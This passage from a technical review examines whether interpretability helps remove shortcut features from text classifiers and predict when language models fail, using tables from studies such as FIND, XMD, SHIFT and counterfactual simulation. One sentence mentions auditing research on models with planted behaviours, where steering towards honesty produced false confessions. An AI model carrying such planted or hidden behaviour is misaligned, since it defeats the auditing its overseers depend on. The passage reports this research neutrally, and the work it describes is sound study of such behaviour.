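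Their survey covers 15 studies, including Koh and Liang's correction of spam labels with influence functions. Thirteen dealt with text classification, and five used the 20 Newsgroups posts. Only two repaired pretrained language models (BERT and RoBERTa), and four simulated the human corrections. The survey also repeats a criticism that the faults in such studies are often so obvious that basic text cleaning could remove them. No study had tested which kind of update suits which task or model, so most of the evidence consists of one method's results before and after a repair.

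### Deleting words

The LIME paper includes an early example of using explanations to find and repair a model's flaws. Ribeiro and colleagues started with their original newsgroup classifier, which did little better than guessing on web pages about religion. Ten crowd workers each saw ten posts, with the ten highest-scoring words for each post, and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each worker's words from the training data and retrained, producing ten new classifiers. Five new workers then corrected each of these, and a third round produced 250 classifiers.

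Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. It rose more when submodular pick chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of working time, and workers with submodular pick removed about 200 words on average. At least half of the workers chose 174 of those words, so the result did not depend on a few unusually perceptive people.

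The experiment had no group that chose words to remove without seeing explanations, for example from a list of the most common words in each class. Stripping the headers automatically would also have removed some of the same words, but it would not have fully repaired the classifier. Ribeiro notes in his thesis that without headers, the classifier relies on the names of people who posted often.

### Switching off learned features

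Deleting a word removes it from every text, even where it is useful. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, worked on the features that a network builds from words. Their classifiers were small convolutional networks, which turn a text into 30 numbers, each responding to certain short phrases. A final layer converts these numbers into class probabilities:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

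Here f is the list of 30 features, W holds their weights for each class, and b is a constant for each class. Q is a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies the weights entry by entry. For each feature, crowd workers saw a cloud of the phrases that activated it most and said which class the phrases suggested. If the majority didn't choose the class that the feature supported in the network, the researchers set that feature's column of Q to zero. They then retrained the final layer on the original data.

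On the newsgroup task, this switched off about 14 of the 30 features, many of which had responded to posters' names, such as Keith and Schneider. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives both classes equal weight, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on Ribeiro and colleagues' web pages. Removing a shortcut should produce this pattern, since the shortcut had been helping on the newsgroup test set.

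The gain was smaller in a clothing-review classifier with no obvious shortcut. One of its features responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in praise for children's clothes. Switching off six features slightly improved the classifier's average score on reviews of music, other products and restaurants.

Results on gender bias were mixed. In a classifier that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', the workers' choices reduced the gap in false positives between men and women from 0.250 to 0.163, and the gap in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. In a classifier of abusive language, their choices increased the bias. The workers kept some features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", because such phrases are both abusive and about women. One annotator then switched off the 18 features, out of 30, that involved gendered words. This reduced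 most of the bias measures but also lowered the F1 score on the original dataset by 4%.

A mask can only keep or remove a whole feature, so it can't separate abuse from gender when one feature encodes both. Larger networks have the same problem and many more features to inspect (BERT's final representation has 768).

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Developers can also tell a model during training which inputs to ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a penalty to the loss:

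L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term is for right answers. yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that class. The term is small when the correct classes get high probabilities.
- The second term is for right reasons. A_nd is 1 if a person has marked input d as irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative is a gradient like those used to score words, so the model pays for reacting to anything marked.
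- The third term is a standard one that keeps the model's parameters, θ, small.

Suppose model A predicts praise with probability σ(4x − 2), where x is 1 if the review contains "friend" and 0 if it doesn't, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.88 with the word and 0.12 without it. The derivative in the second term is 4 × (1 − 2p), where p is the probability of praise, so its size is 3.05 in both cases. Marking "friend" as irrelevant therefore adds a penalty of 3.05², or about 9.3, for every review, before multiplication by λ₁. Lowering the weight of 4 reduces this penalty. The penalty applies even to reviews without the word because the derivative reflects what adding it would do, whereas LIME scores only words that are present.

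Choosing λ₁ is awkward because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, which usually contains the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size.

In their clearest test, the researchers used pictures of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. In the training data, the patch's shade indicated the digit. On test pictures with random shades, a network trained in the usual way was only 55% accurate. A network trained with the patches marked as irrelevant matched the 96% accuracy of one trained and tested on digits without patches. The researchers also used the newsgroup data, without human marks. They trained a series of models, penalising each for relying on the inputs that had mattered most to earlier ones, so that an expert could choose among them. Accuracy on the test posts was unstable, so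 the paper doesn't establish that the penalty can repair a text classifier.

Later work on text mostly did the reverse, training models to rely on words that people had marked as good reasons for the label. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) evaluated this approach on two tasks and six datasets. It tested models on data from new sources, on test examples edited to change their meaning, and on template sentences like those in CheckList. This training made little difference in-distribution but sometimes brought large gains out-of-distribution. Time spent marking reasons also improved out-of-distribution results more than the same time spent labelling extra examples.

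In *XMD*, Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022) built the method into a tool where users click on words to mark those that should matter more or less to the model. They trained a sentiment classifier on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and tested two versions of the penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Penalty | SST | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Other film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
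| None | 93.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| Squared error | 94.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| Absolute error | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

The results on hate speech were less encouraging. The researchers penalised reliance on group names, such as "muslims", in six ways, and every version lowered accuracy on at least one of the three new datasets. No users took part in either accuracy test, because the corrections came from existing annotations and word lists.

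The gains on sentiment also look less impressive beside a later study, *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024), which trained the same type of network on SST 15 times for each method. Without any penalty, the network averaged an F1 score of 94.4 on Yelp and 91.0 on the other film reviews, well above the unpenalised accuracies in the table, so XMD may have started from an unusually weak model. In that study, the ordinary penalty added at most about two points on average, mainly by producing fewer models that did badly on new data.

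The penalty also probably did not change what the models relied on. When it was applied to attention in the top layer, the chance that a marked word outscored an unmarked one rose from 36% to 79% as measured by that same attention, but only from 59% to 65% as measured by ALTI. A third method showed no change. Training had reduced the penalty, but the network still processed the text largely as before.

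Ferreira and colleagues then forced the penalty close to its minimum, using scores that follow information through the whole network. This moved the models towards the marked words but made them classify worse. With one of these scoring methods, the average F1 score on film reviews fell from 91.0 to 75.8. People mark the words that justify a label, and a classifier may need other words as well. Penalising one known shortcut constrains a model less than training it to copy people's reasons, so these results are weaker evidence against the original method of Ross and colleagues.

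### Finding shortcut words across datasets

All these repairs depend on people to notice the bad words or features. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, automated most of the search:

1. Use attention scores to list the words that matter most to a BERT classifier.
2. Repeat this on a second dataset for the same task, and keep the words that matter much more on the first. "Great" should matter in reviews of any kind, whereas "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews.
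3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms. If accuracy hardly changes, drop the word from the list, because it is probably a real clue that happens to be specific to one subject, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews.

Crowd workers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The table shows the share of the top 50 words they considered shortcuts.

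| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The list for kitchen products was mostly brand names and utensils. For film reviews, two thirds of the final list were still false alarms, so someone has to check it.

Wang and colleagues masked the confirmed shortcuts in the training data and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy on other kinds of reviews changed by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. The method finds words that people consider irrelevant, but masking them made little difference to how well the classifiers generalised.

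In a second task, the classifier had to tell surgeons from other physicians, using data in which female surgeons were rare. Hiding gendered words and other shortcuts in training narrowed the accuracy gap between men's and women's biographies from 5.5 points to 0.9. The gap narrowed because accuracy on women's biographies fell from 99.5% to 92.4%, while accuracy on men's fell only slightly, from 94.0% to 93.3%. This doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier got worse at the task, because calling almost every woman a non-surgeon gives high accuracy when the data contains few female surgeons. A test set with equal numbers of female surgeons and other female physicians would have shown whether it did.

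### Removing features inside a language model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such a balanced test. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels gave no reason to prefer profession over gender. The repair method, SHIFT, divides the model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders and then takes four steps:

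1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss. The effect is m(x | a = 0) − m(x), where m is the loss on text x and a is the feature's activation. A calculation based on integrated gradients estimates this for all features without switching them off one by one.
2. Have a person inspect the features with large effects, by looking at the texts that activate them and the words they promote.
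3. Set the features judged irrelevant to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data.

Step 1 found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the output matched the person's gender, so 50 is chance level. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

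| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Probe that uses only named concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed with help from balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT removed nearly all the model's reliance on gender without any labelled example that separated gender from profession. Retraining on the biased data didn't bring the shortcut back through the remaining features, though it could have. Individual neurons were much less useful, and Marks and colleagues gave up judging them by hand because hardly any had a clear meaning.

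This is the strongest repair in the group, though the task was favourable. Anyone would recognise gender as irrelevant to profession, and the comparisons did not include simply deleting words like "she" from the biographies. SHIFT also needs a good sparse autoencoder. The one used here left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations as error, which a person can't inspect. A subtler shortcut might be in that error, or might share a feature with something useful, as in FIND.

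There is less evidence from larger language models. The 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still uses SHIFT and the link between gender and profession to illustrate this kind of editing. Two experiments on larger models changed similar internal features, but mainly to investigate faults. In one, Lindsey and colleagues weakened a planted habit in a Claude model by suppressing features. In the other, steering AuditBench's models towards honesty also produced false confessions. A developer who edits a general-purpose model would have to test much more than the behaviour they wanted to change.

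### Repairs that need no explanation

Other methods reduce reliance on shortcuts without examining what a model uses. One is to give more weight to training examples in which the shortcut fails. Suppose that in the hotel company's training data, as in its test set, the word "friend" points to the correct label in 1,900 reviews and the wrong one in 100. If each of the 100 counts 19 times, both groups matter equally. Model A's weighted accuracy then falls to 50%, while model B's stays at 95%, so training favours B's rule. A stricter version minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

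min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g.

Another method retrains only the network's last layer, using data in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated. This can work if the network has already learned the right features but gives them too little weight.

The last row of the SHIFT table shows a simple classifier trained on balanced data, which is close to this second method. It did slightly better than SHIFT on the worst group and equally well overall, so a developer who has balanced data may not need explanations. Marks and colleagues point out that nearly all such methods require some labelled data in which the shortcut is less reliable than the real signal. Their training set had no male nurses or female professors, so there were no exceptions to reweight.

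Explanations should help most when the training data has few exceptions or when nobody knows which groups to compare. The studies of LIME, FIND and XMD don't show how much explanations add in easier cases, because they include no comparison with reweighting or last-layer retraining.

### When removing a shortcut lowers accuracy

A repaired model often does worse on the old test set, where the shortcut still works. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature occurs equally often with each label. Their theory covers linear models with so many parameters that many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Removing a feature changes which of these sets training produces.

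An invented example shows how removing a spurious feature can make predictions worse. A guest's rating is the number of compliments about the room plus the number about breakfast. Guests write one exclamation mark for each room compliment and one for every two breakfast compliments. The training reviews mention only rooms, so the number of compliments, the number of exclamation marks and the rating are always equal. A linear model trained to keep its weights small gives room compliments and exclamation marks a weight of 0.5 each. For a new review with two breakfast compliments, no room compliments and one exclamation mark, it predicts 0.5, while the true rating is 2. Without exclamation marks, the model puts all its weight on room compliments and predicts 0, an even larger error. Exclamation marks don't determine the rating, but they were the model's only source of information about breakfast,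 because the training reviews had no breakfast compliments.

Khani and Liang also show that removing one spurious feature can make a model more vulnerable to others. Experiments on toxic comments and celebrity photographs were consistent with the theory. They recommend robust self-training, in which the original model labels more unlabelled examples and a new model learns from them without relying on the spurious feature. In the hotel example, the extra reviews would include some about breakfast. The original model would rate these too low but above zero, and the new model could learn from those ratings to give breakfast compliments some weight of their own.

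## Prediction experiments: can internals show when a model will fail

A developer who can't remove a fault, or doesn't know about it, can still try to predict when the model will be wrong. People could then check the doubtful outputs, and the developer could avoid using the model on texts it handles badly. The third claim for interpretability is that a model's internals can provide such warnings. Researchers test this claim by computing a score from the internals, without using the right answers, and measuring how well the score predicts failure. Some studies predict which of a model's outputs are wrong, and others predict which of many models will fail on unfamiliar text.

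### The model's own confidence

The probability a language model gives its own output can already serve as a warning of failure, and it takes little extra computation to get. A model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that outputs given 80% are right about 80% of the time. Picking out doubtful outputs only requires wrong answers to get lower probabilities than right ones. AUC-ROC measures how well the probabilities separate the two (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Halving every probability would ruin a well-calibrated model's calibration but leave its AUC-ROC unchanged.

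Calibration tends to fail under distribution shift because training fits the probabilities to the old data. Suppose model A, the hotel classifier, learned to give every label a probability of 95%, which matches its accuracy on the first site. On the second site it is right only half the time, but it still gives every label 95%, because nothing in a review shows that the word "friend" no longer predicts the label. Its confidence also can't help separate right labels from wrong ones, since both get the same probability.

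Inspecting model A's internals wouldn't separate its right labels from its wrong ones any better, because all the labels depend on the same word. The company could use an explanation to anticipate errors on the second site as a whole, but not on a particular review. Internals can reveal individual errors only if the model reaches its wrong answers differently from its right ones.

For an answer of several tokens, a common measure of confidence is the average log-probability:

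confidence = (1/n) × Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. Developers often improve calibration by temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the model less sure of itself. They choose T on labelled data, and the correction may not suit other data.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's confidence can become less useful for predicting errors when a change in the prompt makes errors more common. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to name the country of a city. With the usual prompt, which began with one worked example, it was 90% accurate. The researchers then gave it two examples from a single country and asked about a city elsewhere. With Vietnamese examples, accuracy was 89% and confidence separated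 right from wrong answers with an AUC-ROC of 0.933. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC-ROC to 0.739, even using the best of four ways of computing confidence. The worst scored 0.504.

### Finding a variable by swapping activations

Huang and colleagues' alternative starts from how the model solves a task when it succeeds. In one of their tasks, PriceTag, the model has to say whether an item's price lies within a range, for example whether a $5 item costs between $2 and $8. One way to do this is to make two checks and combine them:

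- P is true if the price is above the lower bound.
- Q is true if the price is below the upper bound.
- The answer is "yes" if P and Q are both true.

Earlier researchers had proposed this account of how language models do the task. It treats P and Q as causal variables, intermediate results that the model computes and then uses. Swapping activations between two prompts tests whether a particular part of the network holds such a variable:

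1. Run the model on a base prompt, such as a $1 item and a range of $2 to $8. P is false and Q is true, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a source prompt, such as a $5 item and a range of $3 to $9. Both checks are true.
3. Run the base prompt again, but replace the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds P with the same part from the source prompt.
4. Compare the new output with what the account predicts. P is now true and Q is still true, so the model should answer "yes".

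If the model now classifies a $1 item as costing between $2 and $8, the replaced part evidently carried the result of the lower-bound check.

A variable rarely has neurons to itself, so the swap replaces directions in the hidden state:

h_new = h_base − Πh_base + Πh_source

Here Π picks out the component of a hidden state along the chosen directions. If a hidden state had only two numbers and the first held P, swapping P from (−3, 5) into (3, 7) would give (−3, 7).

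Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds the directions by training. Huang and colleagues gave it 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly, and it adjusted the directions until the outputs after a swap matched the predictions as often as possible. In Llama, the best place for both checks was the token for the whole-dollar part of the item's price, in layers 8–10 for P and layers 11–12 for Q. The model also seemed to skip the second check when the first failed, which doesn't change the answer.

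DAS selects whichever directions produce the predicted outputs, so a good match on its training pairs is weak evidence that the account is right. Predicting errors on new kinds of prompt is a harder test.

### Two ways to predict errors

Counterfactual simulation checks whether a new answer came about in the same way as the model's earlier correct answers. Suppose the new prompt uses an unfamiliar currency symbol, the item costs 2.50 and the range is 4 to 9. The model answers "yes", which is wrong. Under the two-check account, a "yes" means that the model computed P as true. The method takes the part of the hidden state that should hold P and inserts it into prompts from the verified set, which the model is known to have answered correctly. One of these might be the $1 item with a range of $2 to $8. If the inserted part really carries "true", the output should change to "yes". The score is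 the share of swaps that give the predicted output:

score = (1/k) × Σ [output after swap i = predicted output]

where k is the number of verified prompts and each bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. If only three of ten swaps work, the score is 0.3, and the "yes" probably didn't come from the usual check. The method then repeats the procedure for Q.

A low score means the usual mechanism broke down, which is not quite the same as the answer being wrong. If the model misread 2.50 as 5 and then made the usual checks, every swap would work and the wrong answer would get a high score.

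Value probing is cheaper. It trains a small linear classifier on the verified prompts to read the variable's value from the directions that DAS found. For a new prompt, the score is the probability of the classifier's most likely value:

score = max over v of τ(v)

where τ(v) is the probability that the variable has value v. If the classifier gives "P is true" a probability of 0.98, the score is 0.98. If it gives 0.55, the hidden state lies near the boundary between true and false, and the answer is suspect.

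The usual alternative is a correctness probe, a classifier trained directly on internal states labelled "right answer" or "wrong answer". Training it requires examples of wrong answers, which may be rare or hard to collect. The two new methods don't need wrong answers, but someone has to know the task well enough to propose a causal variable.

### Results on five tasks

Besides PriceTag, Huang and colleagues used four tasks:

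- IOI: pick out the name that appears only once in a short passage about two people. The variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name.
- RAVEL: name the country of a city. The variable is the country.
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. The variable is the position of the chosen option.
- UnlearnHP: obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books when asked which book a passage comes from. The variable is whether to refuse.

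The researchers changed each task's prompts in two ways, choosing changes that kept the task the same but noticeably lowered accuracy. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. The table gives AUC-ROC on familiar prompts and then on changed ones, for one change per task. The confidence figures are the best of four settings, which slightly favours confidence. The correctness probe reads the last token of the prompt.

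| Task and change | Task accuracy | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| RAVEL, template in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.836 → 0.908 | 0.895 → 0.808 | 0.924 → 0.939 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
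| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changed sets and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. In the experiment with example cities from a single country, where confidence was unreliable, it scored 0.932 with Vietnamese examples and 0.931 with Surinamese ones.

The correctness probes transferred badly. On PriceTag, the probe looked almost perfect until the currency symbol changed. On reworded IOI prompts it scored 0.444, worse than guessing. A probe trained on right and wrong answers can learn any feature that correlates with errors in its training data, much as a classifier learns shortcuts. Huang and colleagues cite Orgad and colleagues (2024) on the difficulty of finding internal signs of correctness that carry over to other tasks and datasets.

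Probing the causal variable instead of the last token of the prompt improved prediction on some tasks. The AUC-ROC rose from 0.607 to 0.806 with Chinese names, but only from 0.627 to 0.693 with the new currency symbol. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the variable is at the last token of the prompt, so the two probes used the same location and scored almost the same. The advantage of counterfactual simulation may come partly from testing what the variable does, which a probe can't do.

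Value probing was erratic, scoring 0.777 with the new currency symbol but 0.611 with Chinese names. One possible reason is that a linear classifier can assign high confidence even to hidden states far from those in its training data.

Confidence separated right from wrong answers better on the Japanese prompts than on the familiar ones, and it scored 0.931 on the longer Harry Potter passages. But the best way to compute confidence also changed, which is a problem for developers. Scoring only the tokens that state the answer worked best on the longer passages but was no better than guessing on the reworded prompts (0.491).

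The advantage of counterfactual simulation was largest on IOI, a task whose mechanism researchers know well. It was small on MMLU, where the known variable covers the multiple-choice format but not the subject matter. This pattern limits the method's practical value, because anyone who knows the rule for PriceTag or IOI can compute the right answer with a few lines of code and doesn't need to predict errors. RAVEL is a better case for the method, because knowing that the model retrieves a country doesn't tell a user which country is right.

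The variables generally predicted errors better as the swaps became more accurate, but some variables in early layers had strong causal effects and still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

Most of the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 on familiar RAVEL prompts when the researchers compared whole answers, but 0.608 when they used the probabilities of the first few tokens. Confidence scored at most 0.649. The researchers didn't run the method on a 70-billion-parameter model because each prediction requires many extra runs.

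Balanced test sets also make error detection look easier than it would be in use. A model with 92% accuracy makes about eight errors in 100 outputs. A detector that caught 80% of errors and wrongly flagged 20% of correct outputs would catch about six of those errors and raise about 18 false alarms. Whether such a detector helps depends on what people do with its warnings.

### Predicting which rule a model will follow

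Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict how a whole model would treat unfamiliar text. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

- Equal count: the string contains as many closing brackets as opening ones.
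- Nested: the counts are equal, and at no point from left to right have there been more closing brackets than opening ones.

If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the equal-count rule requires o(n) = c(n). The nested rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

| String | Equal count | Nested | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
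| `(())` | true | true | training and ordinary test |
| `((()` | false | false | training and ordinary test |
| `())(` | true | false | unfamiliar test |

The models differed in their number of layers and attention heads, their random starting values, the order of the training data and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. All reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the familiar kinds. On 1,000 strings of the unfamiliar kind, 66 models answered "true" every time, as the equal-count rule requires. Another 28 answered "false" at least 90% of the time, which is close to what the nested rule requires. Like the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained, these models had nearly the same test score but behaved very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

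Eighteen of the one-layer models instead answered "true" on the unfamiliar strings if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. They can't have labelled the familiar strings this way, because the rule gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

To predict a model's rule from its internals, Li and colleagues examined attention. The models produce their label at a marker at the end of the string, so the attention from that marker to each bracket shows which brackets the model uses. A position is a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In `())(`, only the third bracket is a violation. Familiar strings can also contain violations, as in `()))`, but a model that only counts brackets doesn't need to distinguish violations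 from other brackets. The researchers therefore looked for attention heads that made this distinction. They called a head hierarchical if, in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other brackets, it gave all the violations more attention than the other brackets or gave them all less.

No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none followed the nested rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the unfamiliar strings "false", as the nested rule does. However, only 68% of the models that labelled the strings this way had such a head.

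Li and colleagues also tested their predictions on held-out models and compared them with those of a simple baseline that used only the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay). The other predictor in the table is a classifier that uses five general statistics of attention, such as how much falls on the last tenth of the string. The figures are AUC-ROC for identifying the models that follow the nested rule.

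| Information used | Settings shared with other models | New combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When a developer has already tested similar models, the training settings predict failure better than the internals do, so there is no need to examine the internals. For a model trained with new settings, the settings were close to useless as a predictor, while the internals were still moderately predictive. Only six combinations of settings produced models of both kinds, so the right-hand column is based on few cases.

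The result also held in a second task, turning English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gives the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where only moving the main clause's auxiliary gives a grammatical question. Li and colleagues studied 79 models that scored perfectly on familiar sentences. Attention heads that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary predicted which models would follow the grammatical rule, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76.

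*OOD-Probe* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022), an earlier study of image classifiers, had less consistent results. It measured how accurately probes could identify an image's source. Higher probe accuracy mostly went with better performance on new sources in three datasets and with worse performance in a fourth.

One objection is that running the 1,000 unfamiliar strings would have shown each model's rule directly. Anyone who can name both rules can write that test, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS. Using attention statistics doesn't require anyone to think of violations, but the classifier had to learn from 150 models whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings the researchers already knew. Predictions from internals would be most useful when nobody has the unfamiliar data, but these experiments only imitate that situation.

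### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

Li and colleagues then checked whether the hierarchical heads produce the nested rule. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the string, which erases any attention pattern, and tested the models again. Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two kinds:

- A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations.
- A sign-matching head attends to violations if the string's last bracket is one, and otherwise to the other brackets.

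Violation-detecting heads and sign-matching heads were both more common in models that followed the nested rule. When the researchers made attention uniform, models with violation-detecting heads followed the rule less closely, as one would expect if those heads help to apply it. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more closely, so those heads hindered the rule even though they were more common in models that used it. The effects were in the same direction when the researchers changed one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

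Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are by-products of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. A doctor could use such a link without believing that hair colour affects pain.

This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that only features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behaviour. That conclusion now looks too strong as a general statement, but it came from comparing inputs to one model, where an unused feature may change with irrelevant details of the prompt. Li and colleagues instead compared different models, where an unused feature can reflect how training went. Such a feature is informative only as long as new models come from similar training, which may be why the hierarchical heads predicted less well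 for new combinations of settings.

The evidence for suppression comes from heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, but a prediction has to use heads classified on familiar ones. When the heads were classified on familiar strings, spreading their attention evenly tended to make models of both kinds follow the nested rule less closely. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings also switched to favouring violations on the unfamiliar ones. The bracket experiment therefore gives only limited evidence that a pattern seen on familiar data can predict a rule while suppressing it.

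The question-formation models provide clearer evidence that a pattern can predict a model's behaviour without causing it. Erasing the attention patterns of the predictive heads changed the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

In the bracket experiment, spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average but substantially changed behaviour on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A model may have backup mechanisms that compensate for a lost head on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones, so finding no effect on familiar data doesn't show that a mechanism is unimportant.

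### Irrelevant details in physics problems

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, November 2026) compared internals with a stronger version of the low-compute baseline. It used 155 families of physics problems. Each family has four versions that differ in one detail, and algebra software proved that this detail can't affect the answer. In one family, the model has to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory whose floor area is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 joules each time, but the probability it gave to that answer was almost three times as high with the smallest floor as with the largest.

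Mishra and colleagues called a family sensitive if the log-probability of the right answer fell by at least 0.5 between the first version and any other:

S = max over j of [log p(answer | version 1) − log p(answer | version j)]

A fall of 0.5 means the probability dropped by a factor of about 1.65. By this standard, of 140 families, Qwen was sensitive on 50% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 22.9%. The largest drops came when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem with a correct answer of 6.928, mentioning a torque of 6.9 newton-metres in an unconnected system cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of more than 20,000.

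The researchers then tried to predict, before Qwen wrote anything, which families were sensitive. Their main candidate was a linear probe on Qwen's hidden states, averaged over the four versions. The strongest alternative was a classifier trained on the same labels but given token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| Predictor | AUC-ROC |
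|---|---|
| Probe for correct answers | 0.766 |
| Probe for sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Token entropy, trained on the same labels | 0.727 |
| Words of the problem | 0.651 |
| The model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.480 |

The sensitivity probe's lead of 0.033 over entropy could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.074 to 0.141. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 10% of the stable families, the probe missed 71.4% of the sensitive ones and entropy missed 64.3%, so neither would make a dependable alarm. The comparison may favor entropy, because the label is a change in the model's confidence.

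Mishra and colleagues argue that studies should compare probes with the best signal that takes little compute, trained on the same labels and scored on the same examples. Their probe would have looked clearly useful if they had compared it only with a baseline that used the words of the problem. Huang and colleagues' comparison was less strict because they only adjusted the temperature of the confidence scores, rather than training a classifier on several signs of uncertainty.

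It is also unclear whether the probe works on new kinds of problem. When the researchers held out whole areas of physics, the probe scored 0.750, but probes trained on shuffled labels did about as well (p = 0.368). In the main test, 71% of the held-out families had close relatives among the training families. A probe frozen before the researchers built 15 new families scored 0.820 on them, but that score mostly reflected a difference between two types of irrelevant detail, and within each type the probe scored below 0.69.

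In Qwen, internals were more useful for locating the cause of the problem than for predicting where it would occur. Switching off four attention heads in layer 16 removed nearly all of the model's drop in confidence on 20 strongly affected families, and one of the four heads accounted for almost all of the effect. Random changes of the same size did almost nothing, and accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a reasoning model from DeepSeek.

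### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

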